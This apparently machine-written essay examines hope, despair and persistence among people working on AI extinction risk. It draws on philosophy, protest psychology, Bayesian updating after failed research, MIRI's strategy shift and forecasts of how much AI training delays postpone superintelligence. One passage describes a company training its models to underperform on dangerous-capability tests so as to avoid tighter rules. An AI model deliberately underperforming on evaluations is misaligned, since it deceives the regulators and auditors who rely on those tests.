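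But a person in despair can meet both of this account's conditions. Adrienne Martin, in *How We Hope* (2013), describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join an early drug trial. Both want to be cured and know that the drug has less than a 1% chance of helping them. Bess says that the hope of being the lucky patient keeps her going, while Alan says that he joined mainly to help future patients. Their desires and estimates could be identical, so Bess's stronger hope seems to involve something else.

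Chignell's *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* (2020) attributes the difference between hope and despair to attention. A person is in despair if she keeps thinking of a cure as massively improbable, and is hoping if she tends to think of it as something that could happen. She can move from one state to the other without changing her estimate of the probability, although this is harder when the chance is small.

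Other accounts of hope add planning. Martin thinks a hopeful person treats the chance as good enough to justify certain feelings, daydreams and plans. Bess might look up hotels for next summer. Philip Pettit goes further and says someone with a substantial hope acts as if the outcome were more likely than her evidence suggests, which keeps her from losing heart at every piece of bad news.

Pettit's version is risky for people who work on AI. A campaigner can sensibly train inspectors in case a treaty is signed. If she also stops preparing for a world without a treaty, she is relying on an outcome she thinks unlikely. She has then begun to do what Yudkowsky warned about, which is to assume away one unwelcome fact after another.

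Chignell adds that someone who organizes her life around a hope, such as the hope of perpetual peace, needs at least a rough idea of how the world could get there. A campaigner who hopes for an AI treaty would similarly need some idea of which governments might sign first and how inspectors could detect a secret training run. Evidence can undermine such an idea even though it isn't an estimate of the odds.

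Resilience, like hope, might keep people going. Morton and Paul argue in *Grit* that people often quit because they lose confidence that more effort will succeed. Those who persevere tend to be "epistemically resilient", meaning that a setback doesn't easily change their minds about their chances. Morton and Paul think such resilience can be rational to some extent. But Sarah Paul says in *Plan B* (2022) that a person with unfavourable evidence should be at most agnostic about whether she will succeed. So a researcher whose third experiment fails may be entitled to wait for the fourth before lowering her estimate of her chances much, but not to believe that the fourth will work.

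### Kant's argument against despair

Demoralization is a loss of resolve caused by the belief that one's effort is futile. Chignell says it happens in two stages and gives the example of a woman called Hope, who likes fried chicken but thinks it is wrong to buy it from factory farms. Her local chain will order 5,000 fewer chickens only if its monthly sales fall below a threshold, which hasn't happened in ten years. If she doesn't buy a sandwich, the chain will almost certainly throw one more away.

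Hope doesn't think this makes buying the sandwich right. She may object to being complicit, for instance, whether or not her boycott works. But she becomes discouraged, and then she can no longer make herself do what she still believes she should. Chignell calls this combination despair.

Kant saw the same danger, although he thought that duty doesn't depend on results. He describes a righteous atheist, like the philosopher Spinoza, who wants no reward for doing good. This man sees honest people suffer poverty, illness and early death just as animals do, until one wide grave swallows them all. Kant thinks that even he will give up unless he accepts that a moral author of the world exists. Chignell reconstructs the argument in 15 steps, which reduce to these:

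1. A person ought to do what is right.
2. If she cannot hope that the world will become just, she will be discouraged.
3. Discouragement will destroy her resolve, and she will stop doing what is right.
4. So she has a moral reason to keep hoping.
5. A hope this deep requires her to accept that a just world is really possible, and only God could make it possible.
6. No evidence settles whether God exists.
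7. So she may have faith that God exists, for moral reasons, as long as she doesn't claim to know it.

The sixth step stops this from being plain wishful thinking. Kant allows faith only where the evidence leaves a question open, and a person must give it up if better evidence against it turns up.

Many readers doubt that only God could make a just world possible, and Chignell thinks it is plainly false that only God could make Hope's chicken boycott make a difference. This could be the month when sales are exactly at the threshold and her choice saves 5,000 birds. She could focus on that possibility, but he admits that most people would find this hard. She also can't have faith that her choice will cause many other people to stop buying chicken, because she can see how few people follow her on Twitter.

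Chignell suggests that she could instead have faith that her choice is evidence of what others will do. A good reason that persuades her may also persuade people like her elsewhere, even if they never hear of her. He compares this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with another box containing $1,000. A predictor who is almost never wrong has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box can't cause the million to be there, but it is strong evidence that the money is there. Philosophers disagree about whether this evidence is a reason to leave the $1,000.

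An engineer thinking of resigning from an AI company might likewise take her decision as a sign that colleagues with the same worries will resign too. But she can soon count how many do. If none has resigned after two years, the question is much less open, and she has less room for faith that they will.

The argument also rests on two psychological claims, in its second and third steps, and Chignell calls his evidence for them "anecdotal and conjectural". He cites a meat industry group's report that about 65% of Americans who call themselves vegetarians admit to having eaten meat in the past 24 hours. That may show that their resolve is weak, but it doesn't show that a sense of futility weakened it. Albert Camus rejected Kant's conclusion altogether and thought people could accept the demands of morality in a world where justice is never achieved.

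Existential risk raises a further difficulty, because an organizer may be unable to tell whether her campaign will slow the AI race or speed it up. Her evidence is then ambiguous in the way the sixth step requires, and faith that the campaign helps will make it easier for her to continue with something that may be making extinction more likely. But the argument starts from an act that a person already ought to do, and she hasn't established that she ought to campaign. She needs independent grounds for thinking that her work helps before she relies on faith to protect her resolve.

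### When confidence helps bring success

In *Is Life Worth Living?* (1895), the philosopher William James described a case where faith, unlike Kant's, makes what is believed more likely to come true. A mountaineer has climbed to a place she can escape only by a terrible leap. If she trusts herself, her feet will be steady enough to make it, but if she doubts, she will hesitate until she is weak and trembling, then jump in despair and fall.

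Suppose a climber has a 90% chance of making a jump if she expects to succeed, and a 20% chance if she expects to fail. She can't choose between the two expectations by asking which is accurate, since either would be accurate once she adopted it. She might as well adopt the one that makes her more likely to get across. But if confidence only raised her chance from 20% to 30%, the belief that she would probably succeed would be false, even though it helped her.

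Most existential risks are much more like the second case, because confidence can help a climber's legs but has no effect on an asteroid. Confidence may make a mathematician work harder, but Gowers supposes that each of 100 mathematicians adds only 0.001 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. If confidence doubled one mathematician's contribution, it would add another 0.001 points. But he might have gained that confidence by raising his estimate of survival from 50% to 90%, which would then be almost 40 points too high. Confidence can also do harm, since a company that is sure its AI is safe will probably test it less.

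James's case fits best where success depends on what people expect of one another. Two governments may each be willing to limit AI development only if each expects the other to do the same. Shared confidence could then help produce a treaty, and shared despair could prevent one. This is part of what Amodei means when he calls belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. But ministers need to have this confidence, and a campaigner's private optimism won't give it to them. The governments could also make conditional promises, which don't require either to predict success.

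It is also unclear whether people can believe things on purpose in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who has no evidence that he can leap a chasm but knows that he will succeed if he believes he can. It questions whether such an act of faith is possible, and whether it would be rational. A climber may lose her confidence if she remembers at the edge that she adopted it because it was useful.

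### Refusing to believe for comfort

Some of the people most pessimistic about AI refuse on principle to adjust their beliefs to feel better. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom (2025) compares expecting extinction to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness, including Bloom's infant daughter. Bloom guesses there is a 3 or 5% chance that things will still go well, and won't accept any comforting falsehood about it. One practical reason is that, in Bloom's view, humanity is in danger largely because people believe what is pleasant and convenient, so doing the same would add to the problem.

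Bloom's guide allows two ways of changing a painful emotion: making one's beliefs truer and changing the world. It rules out believing something false, as well as turning one's attention elsewhere if that makes it harder to deal with the danger. Keeping a gratitude journal is acceptable because it puts good things alongside the bad ones, but losing oneself in drugs or addictive video games is not. Otherwise Bloom recommends letting the bad feelings stay, an approach adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy. A person can accept her fear and still fight the danger.

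The rule also forbids exaggerating the danger. Bloom finds uncertainty so hard to bear that certain doom can seem better, and suspects that bad news hurts less if one has already given up. Rounding a 95% chance of extinction up to 100% can therefore also be a comforting falsehood.

Bloom also refuses to find hope in the thought that "there's a chance", which sounds like rejecting Chignell's advice to concentrate on the possibility of success. Bloom worries that people who say 3% may feel, at gut level, that the chance is much higher. In a footnote, Bloom recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan that feels less than 70% likely to succeed. This would help explain the appeal of log-odds as a target, because a person might be 70% confident of improving the odds a little.

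But neither Bloom nor Chignell wants anyone to raise the estimate itself, and Bloom lets people shift their attention as long as their work doesn't get worse. A researcher who pictures a successful result before each experiment, and then reads the disappointing data carefully, would probably satisfy them both. If she stopped reading safety reports because they spoiled her mood, she would break Bloom's rule.

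One reader told Bloom that focusing so much on doom resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, and proposed spending a few minutes privately arguing that the danger is close to zero. Bloom grants that nobody should stare at the danger all the time, but thinks most people look at it far too little. The thought of "creating space for miracles" keeps Bloom working. Like Yudkowsky in his essay on death with dignity, Bloom wants people to be ready to use a lucky surprise.

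In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky insists on an "epistemic-instrumental firewall", meaning that a person should decide what is true without considering the consequences of believing it. This rules out both James's leap and Kant's faith. Yudkowsky concedes that self-fulfilling beliefs sometimes work for people who expect them to, but he rejects them as a form of lying to oneself.

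Yudkowsky thinks he can get the same benefit without the belief. On some mornings he gets out of bed by picturing himself getting up and letting his brain act on the image a few seconds later. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, and he doesn't think he is any more likely to get up than experience suggests. Velleman, by contrast, once described intentions as self-fulfilling expectations. If Yudkowsky is right, James's climber could picture herself landing on the far side without first deciding that she has a 90% chance.

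A terrified person on a ledge might not be able to keep the picture separate from the prediction. Yudkowsky says he rarely uses the trick himself, and he expects almost nobody else to be able to copy his methods.

Yudkowsky says he stays sane partly by refusing to put the expectation of going mad into his plans. He finds the character driven mad by the end of the world a boring cliché, and reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. His approach is nearly the reverse of the Stoic advice, because he concentrates on the target while the Stoic archer concentrates on his own shooting. A reader objected that avoiding foolish behaviour isn't enough, since someone who always wanted to leave a mark on a lasting world may behave calmly and still have no idea what to do with her life.

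### Hope, feeling and effort

*Fighting without hope*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer named Akash, distinguishes three things that people often confuse when they assume that someone who thinks success is unlikely has given up. Epistemic hope is the belief that a plan will probably work. Emotional hope is feeling good about the plan, whatever its chances. Effort is the time and energy a person puts into it.

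In the post, Alice thinks her plan has an 80% chance of success, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than 10%, but he is proud of his colleagues for attempting something so difficult, and he works hard too. Carol has the same low estimate as Bob and feels frustrated and hopeless, but she still works hard, perhaps out of habit, to impress her friends, or because she wants to protect something. Someone as confident as Alice might instead do very little because she assumes the plan will succeed without her.

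Carol answers the critic who says that a pessimist can't really be trying, though a wish to impress her friends wouldn't justify her work.

A reader of the post describes another source of something like hope. His model of the world gives success less than a 1% chance, but he isn't very confident in the model. He says this makes the chance more uncertain, not higher than he thinks, but it may well be higher. If he puts 90% credence in the model and 10% in views on which the chance is 30%, his overall estimate should be about 3.9%.

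Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and dissident who later became president, gave an interview in the mid-1980s, while Czechoslovakia was still under communist rule. In it he described hope as the certainty that something makes sense, however it turns out, rather than the conviction that it will turn out well.

Havel's kind of hope is easy to understand in a dissident, because telling the truth under a government that depends on lies is worth something even if the government survives. Some work on existential risk is similar, such as warning the public honestly about a dangerous system. But a technical method for controlling AI makes sense mainly because somebody might use it. If its inventor learned that it could never work, this kind of hope would not give her a reason to continue. She needs to believe that her work might help, though not that it will probably succeed.

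Mara van der Lugt defends a related attitude in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), largely with the climate crisis in mind. She argues that pessimism differs from fatalism, and that people can expect a dark future and still fight for a better one because justice and the things they value require it. On her view, activists don't need the promise of success, and cheerful optimism can even hinder them by hiding how serious the situation is.

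Climate activists have an advantage over people who fear extinction, because they can partly succeed. If they fail to stop warming at 1.5 degrees, they can still try to stop it at 1.6, and every tenth of a degree avoided spares somebody harm. A person trying to prevent extinction may have no partial success to aim for, so her pessimism is harder to combine with hope. She can still act for van der Lugt's reasons, as long as her action has some chance of helping.

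The attitudes differ in what they require a person to believe about her chances.

| Attitude | Belief about the odds that it needs |
|---|---|
| Intending to succeed, according to Grice | She will succeed |
| Intending to succeed, according to Davidson | Success is not impossible |
| Doing her best, as the archer does | None about the final result, though she needs some idea of which act would help |
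| Hoping, on the traditional account | Success is possible but not certain |
| Building a life around a hope, according to Chignell | Success is possible, and she can see roughly how it might happen |
| James's confidence | She will succeed |
| Epistemic hope | Her plan will probably work |
| Emotional hope | None |
| Havel's hope | None about how things will turn out, only that the work makes sense |

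If Bob's estimate falls from 10% to 1%, he loses what little epistemic hope he had. He can still intend to succeed in Davidson's sense and be as proud of his colleagues as before. But he should check whether another project now has a better chance, because he would probably feel just as proud if he were working on the wrong one.

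## What studies show about hope, duty and persistence

Psychologists have studied people who keep working for causes that may fail. Most were protesters, and many were climate campaigners. Researchers usually measure several motives in a survey and compare them with how much each person has done for the cause, or says they will do.

### Moral conviction and belief in success

In *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) combined 403 samples, totaling 123,707 people, to compare four motives for collective action, such as joining a protest or signing a petition. The motives were moral conviction (the belief that an issue is a matter of right and wrong), identity (attachment to a group), perceived injustice (which includes anger at unfair treatment) and efficacy (the belief that the group can achieve its aims by acting together). Of the four,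 moral conviction is closest to a duty-based reason for acting, and efficacy to an outcome-based one.

The table gives the average correlations from their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*. A correlation of 0 means that people with more of the motive are no more active than others, and 1 means that motive and activity rise together perfectly.

| Motive | Correlation with intentions and similar measures | Number of results | Correlation with behaviour | Number of results |
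|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group identity | .43 | 210 | .30 | 72 |
| Efficacy | .40 | 183 | .24 | 48 |
| Perceived injustice | .39 | 226 | .25 | 49 |
| Moral conviction | .36 | 73 | .36 | 10 |

Efficacy predicts what people intend to do slightly better than moral conviction does, but it is worse at predicting what they do. Measured by squared correlations, efficacy accounts for 16% of the variation between people in intentions and about 6% in behaviour, while moral conviction accounts for about 13% in both.

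These studies don't establish that a sense of duty gets people to act when belief in success does not. The figure for moral conviction and behaviour comes from only ten results, and its margin of error (.24 to .46) overlaps with the one for efficacy (.18 to .30). "Behaviour" also includes people's own reports of what they did. Most of the studies were surveys, so they can't show whether conviction or action came first. Protesting, for example, may make people feel more strongly about an issue.

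Moral conviction is also hard to separate from the belief that one's group can succeed. In Agostini and van Zomeren's statistical model, people with strong moral convictions tend to hold this belief too, and it forms part of the link between conviction and action. The model's four motives together account for only about 27% of the differences in action.

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), an analysis of 182 results, found that efficacy predicted action less well when people were fighting a structural disadvantage, such as long-standing discrimination, than when they were fighting an incidental one, such as a rise in fees. Existential risk resembles the structural cases in that nobody expects a single protest to end it, though it isn't a disadvantage of one group.

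The supplement offers some reassurance to people who worry that a strong sense of duty leads to sabotage. Moral conviction had a correlation of .37 with peaceful action, but only .19 when the measure included violence. However, the second correlation is still positive and is based on 11 results.

None of these correlations depends on whether the cause is good. Someone who marches for a ban on AI research may be as convinced, angry and persistent as someone who marches against it. They can't both be right about the ban, so a person's persistence is not evidence that they are right.

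### Believing that one's own part counts

People with more faith in their group are more likely to take part. This is puzzling in much the same way as the problem of inefficacy. A campaigner who is sure her movement will win has little reason to give up her weekends for it, since it will probably win without her.

*Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013), by van Zomeren and two colleagues, proposes that participative efficacy also motivates people to act collectively. This is the belief that one's own action contributes to the group's goal. A person can hold it without thinking that the result depends on her alone. In three correlational studies, it helped predict collective action in different groups and situations.

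Participative efficacy also predicted intentions to protest better than faith in victory did in a survey of 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for disruptive protests. In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) asked subscribers whether they intended to take part in lawful actions, such as marches, and in rule-breaking ones, such as roadblocks. After the researchers controlled for the other measures, people who thought the movement would achieve its political aims were no more willing than others to do either.

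Participative efficacy weakly predicted intentions both to take lawful action and to break the rules. Subscribers whose participative efficacy was one standard deviation higher had lawful intentions only 0.07 standard deviations higher and rule-breaking intentions 0.10 higher. Past participation was a stronger predictor (0.24 and 0.18). The strongest predictor of willingness to break the rules was having experienced surveillance, arrest, a fine or jail (0.30).

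These activists seem able to continue without expecting to win, even after suffering consequences. But fewer than 1% of the 160,103 subscribers invited to take the survey gave usable answers. The respondents' median age was 63, and 62% had been on the list for at least three years. Anyone who gave up after an arrest had probably stopped reading the group's emails, so we can't learn why people left from a survey of those who stayed.

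In a smaller survey of 203 current or potential Extinction Rebellion activists, belief that the group could succeed predicted what people intended to do but not what they did. This belief has the same weakness in the larger analysis. Some psychologists suggest that people who persist through failure have motives that newcomers lack, because taking part has made them feel more powerful and closer to other activists. This would help explain why past participation is such a strong predictor, but the same pattern would appear if some people had liked protesting from the start.

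Participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution makes a difference to a group's effort, might suit a pessimistic AI researcher well. She can doubt that anyone will make AI safe and still see that her colleagues use her results. But the belief can be false. Four of Kagan's five rescuers would have been enough, so any one of them who held it would be wrong.

### Hope that spurs action and hope that replaces it

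Psychologists who study stress distinguish problem-focused coping, in which a person tries to change a threatening situation, from emotion-focused coping, in which she tries to feel better about it. Hope could serve either purpose. A campaigner who thinks a treaty is possible may be moved to write to her representative, or she may feel relieved and do nothing.

van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019), in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, tested this in three experiments with 1,020 Americans. In the first, 288 people read that experts thought the world could limit global warming to two degrees, or that this was nearly impossible. The encouraging text raised average hope from 4.16 to 4.43 on a six-point scale. It had no significant effect on people's intentions to join a protest or take similar action, or on their moral conviction, anger or belief in the group. The other two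 experiments also raised hope without raising motivation or intentions. The researchers conclude that hope about the climate seems to work mainly as emotion-focused coping.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. In the first experiment, the text raised hope by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and hope's correlation with intentions was .19. Even if the correlation came entirely from hope's effect on intentions, intentions should have risen by only about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to detect reliably with 1,020 people. The experiments show that a short encouraging text isn't a powerful way to get people to protest, but they don't show that hope took the place of action, since that would require people who became more hopeful to do less.

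In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) had 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The study measured motivation, not behaviour. The optimistic message also described progress that had already happened, which may suggest that the problem is getting smaller without telling readers that anything they do will help.

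The link between hope and engagement depends on what people are hopeful about. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combines 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change, including actions, intentions and support for policies. ("Hopium" is slang for hope that soothes people into doing nothing.) The overall correlation was only .18, but it was .40 for hope about actions people could take themselves, and −.40 for hope that climate change was not a serious problem or would go away without human effort.

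Messages and other attempts to create hope had much smaller effects. On average they raised engagement by 0.08 standard deviations, which means that about 53% of people who received one would score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The most common kind, which told people that society could solve the problem, had no clear effect. Two messages about what the reader could personally contribute had a somewhat larger effect (0.18), but this could be due to chance. Two long activities, such as a training course, had the largest effect (0.49). Only three of the 24 experiments tested whether any effect lasted, and only five of all the studies measured what people actually did.

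It is unclear whether hope has to be a belief or can be just a feeling. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023) concludes that hopeful beliefs are linked to engagement more consistently than hopeful feelings are. But the larger analysis found no significant difference between the two kinds of measure.

Some kinds of doubt are also associated with willingness to act. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research that separated constructive doubt, such as thinking most people are unwilling to act, from fatalistic doubt, such as thinking humans can't fight Mother Nature. The researchers surveyed 1,310 American adults, leaving out those who were sure global warming wasn't happening. People with more constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to sign petitions or contact officials. People with more fatalistic doubt or false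 hope, such as the belief that nature would take care of the problem, were less willing.

False hope and fatalistic doubt often occurred in the same people, with a correlation of .64. Both involve the belief that human effort makes no difference. The link between constructive hope and willingness to act was stronger among people who had more constructive doubt. Someone with both might think that a treaty is possible, but that governments won't sign it unless people push them. Willingness to act was again a measure of intentions, based on what people said they would do if someone they liked and respected invited them.

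Some people act without hope. Researchers asked dozens of people at a climate march what gave them hope. One common answer was that they had none and had come out of a sense of duty and responsibility. Another was that they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw the crowd. Duty may therefore bring people to a march, and hope may come later from being with others. However, the researchers interviewed only people who came, not those who stayed home because they felt hopeless.

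Frightening messages are not reliably better than hopeful ones. Undark also reports on a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries, in which purely catastrophic messages did worse than messages about solutions. But messages that provoked negative emotions were the best at getting people to share climate information on social media. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

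### Guilt and burnout

The survey of 203 activists gives limited support to Soares's claim that guilt works badly as a motive. Guilt and shame did not significantly predict what people had done or intended to do for Extinction Rebellion, and neither did fear or hope. But the researchers questioned people only once, so they could not test Soares's main point, that guilt wears people out over time.

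The evidence on burnout comes largely from interviews. For *Nobody's paying me to cry* (2019), Paul Gorski, Stacy Lopresti-Goodman and Dallas Rising interviewed 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out. The activists attributed their burnout partly to their own sensitivity to animal suffering, and partly to the culture of their organizations and fights with other activists. Because everyone in the study had burned out, it can't show how common burnout is, or whether activists who lasted longer felt less guilt or had kinder colleagues.

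Belonging to a group may therefore both keep people going and exhaust them. A safety researcher whose friends all work on the same problem has company when an experiment fails, but she may also feel that she has let them down if she takes an evening off.

### Believing in the danger and doing nothing

Many people who believe that AI may destroy humanity don't appear to do anything about it. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future, including 20% who thought it very likely (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). None of the survey's questions about AI were about what people had done in response to the danger, so evidence of inaction has to come from other sources.

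*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) concludes that belief in the risk rose but action did not, and cites the size of protests as evidence. A POLITICO poll in mid-September, just after Coxon and Hubinger had spoken out, found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. About 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, in what the organizers described as the largest AI safety protest yet.

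The comparison is weaker than it looks. The march took place in another country, more than six months before the September warnings, so its size can't show how people responded to them. The two polls also asked different questions, and people can see a moderate risk of something they don't think is likely. Still, only 300 people marched, while majorities in the polls accepted the danger, so believing in the danger was clearly not enough to bring many people out.

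One reason may be that the belief is shallow. In the same Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 23% called both likely. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, a smaller share than those who expected it to destroy humanity. In a separate poll, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that any technology would end the human race.

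The question also gave no date for the disaster, so someone who expects it in 300 years can agree that it is likely and reasonably carry on as before. Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives.

A firm belief that the danger is near seems to be only part of what moves people to act. Among the Extinction Rebellion subscribers, concern about the environment didn't predict willingness to act once the researchers accounted for the other motives and emotions, probably in part because nearly all the subscribers were concerned. A person who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% may still think that nothing she does will make a difference, or may not know anyone who is doing anything.

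Experiments on warnings about AI have mostly measured attitudes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against the criticism that talk of extinction distracts the public. It doesn't show whether worried readers will act, but the climate studies suggest that campaigners should give them something specific to do.

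Those studies are a poorer guide to people who work on AI risk for a living. Protesters are usually unpaid and decide each time whether to turn up, while researchers have a salary and colleagues who notice if they are missing. The quality of a researcher's work also matters more than the number of hours. The surveys measure whether people keep taking part, so by that measure a researcher who spends ten years on a method that stopped looking promising in the second year has persisted, though she might have done more good by giving it up.

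## Checking progress when the final result cannot be seen

A researcher needs to notice early that a method is failing so that she can drop it in its second year rather than its tenth. She can't use the final result to judge this, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence that her work helped, and if humanity didn't survive, it would be too late to apply the lesson. She has to rely on things she can observe sooner, all of which can mislead her.

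### Hours walked and gullies cleared

The leader of the rescue team has the same difficulty on the fourth morning. The final result is whether the climber comes down alive. Until then, he can look at intermediate results, such as a fresh footprint or a gully his searchers have ruled out, and at activity, such as the hours they have walked. But searchers can walk for 14 hours in the wrong valley, and the climber may be lying in a gully that someone ruled out in thick fog.

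Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November 2026 Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work. These figures measure effort, not how safe the systems are. A thief may need only one unfixed fault, and the number fixed doesn't show how many remain. About a tenth would remain if there were 20,000 to begin with, and about 91% if there were 200,000.

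Intermediate results, such as a new law or a test that catches a dangerous model, are closer to what matters, but they mislead when they are no longer connected to the final result. Governments can sign a treaty and ignore it. If regulators tighten the rules for any company whose models score too well on a test, the company may train its models to do badly on it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes this tactic, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect it.

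### Three failed tests

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that her line of work helps to make AI safer. She designs a test that the work will pass with probability 0.7 if it helps and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the work fails, she applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She multiplies the odds that the work helps by 0.3/0.7, which lowers them because a failure is less likely if the work helps.

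| Failures so far | Odds that the work helps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.429 (3 to 7) | 30% |
| One | 0.184 | 15.5% |
| Two | 0.079 | 7.3% |
| Three | 0.034 | 3.3% |

After three failures the plan is worth about a ninth of what she first thought. But if she thought there was a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, she should still think so, because the tests were just as likely to fail in a world where AI is harmless.

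On the mountain, a failed search even makes other searches more promising. Suppose the climber is equally likely to be in any of three gullies, and a search finds her 80% of the time when she is there. If a search of one gully fails, the chance that she is in it falls from 33% to 9%, and the chance for each of the others rises to 45%. A researcher can't count on this effect, because the problem of making superintelligent AI safe may have no solution that anyone can find in time, whereas the climber must be somewhere.

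Enough failures should make someone working on an existential risk doubt a whole kind of work. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that technical research can solve the problem. If it can, each line of research has an independent 30% chance of proving useful; otherwise, none will. If five unrelated lines all prove useless, the probability that technical research can solve the problem falls to 14%. That would be a good reason to try another kind of work, but it wouldn't show that the danger was smaller.

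The calculation in the table assumes that the three tests are independent. If she ran all three on the same faulty equipment, the three failures may be little more evidence than one, which leaves her estimate at 15.5%. She might also believe that good ideas usually fail at first. If a useful line of work fails each early test 60% of the time, and a useless one 70%, three failures lower her estimate only to 21%. Allowing for early failure in this way is a reasonable form of the resilience that Morton and Paul describe, provided she chose the 60% before she saw the results.

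### How MIRI changed its plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, has changed how it tries to prevent an AI catastrophe. In a funding update at the end of 2024, MIRI explained that it had spent most of its 24-year history studying how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. It began to scale back this research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it started to move into communications and governance. It had concluded that both its own research and everyone else's "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research.

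MIRI's complaint was that its research was progressing too slowly, and the researcher's test doesn't measure speed. Research can pass every test of whether it helps and still finish five years too late. MIRI therefore didn't have to conclude that its research was worthless, and it continued to support some of it.

A reader of the update complained that it gave hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year. A staff member agreed that it was light on detail, and explained that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, setting up new teams and moving to a larger office. The staff member also thought donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

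MIRI has had more to report since then. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published their book, and in November the MIRI Technical Governance Team released an example international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) listed television and conference appearances, six new papers for an AI governance workshop, and AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. MIRI has also given away 1,000 e-books and compiled a memo, updated in October, of Chinese statements supporting international AI governance.

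Nearly all of this is activity. The draft agreement is more useful than a count of interviews, because a government that wanted a treaty could work from it, but its existence doesn't show that any government wants one. The Chinese statements are evidence about whether a treaty is possible, but they can't show that MIRI's new strategy is working, because by MIRI's account China has signalled its willingness since at least 2017, six years before MIRI changed strategy.

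A better test of the strategy would be whether officials use the draft, or whether governments that had refused to discuss limits on training start discussing them. MIRI could set a deadline for these results and decide in advance what to do if neither has happened by then. Its 2024 update did not specify any such result, and without one, the new strategy could continue for as long as the old one did before anyone judged it too slow.

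### Six weeks or three days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

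The next day the AI Futures Project published a much smaller number. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. He and Amodei may both be right, because six weeks measures what Anthropic gives up in its race with other companies, while two to three days estimates how much time the world gains.

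The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model simulates AI systems taking over an AI company's coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments, and finally all AI research. At each stage, better AI speeds up work on the next AI. Nobody knows the right values for many of the model's inputs, so the forecasters run it many times with different values. The effect of a delay is the difference between the dates when a capability arrives with and without the delay. The median is the middle value of these differences.

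A six-week pause in pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. Its staff keep looking for better methods, with the help of the models they already have, and can use what they find when the training starts in January. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), 42 days without it would put them about two and a half days behind (0.06 × 42).

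A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, and suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such rules would delay superintelligence. The estimate also depends on research continuing during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

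| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

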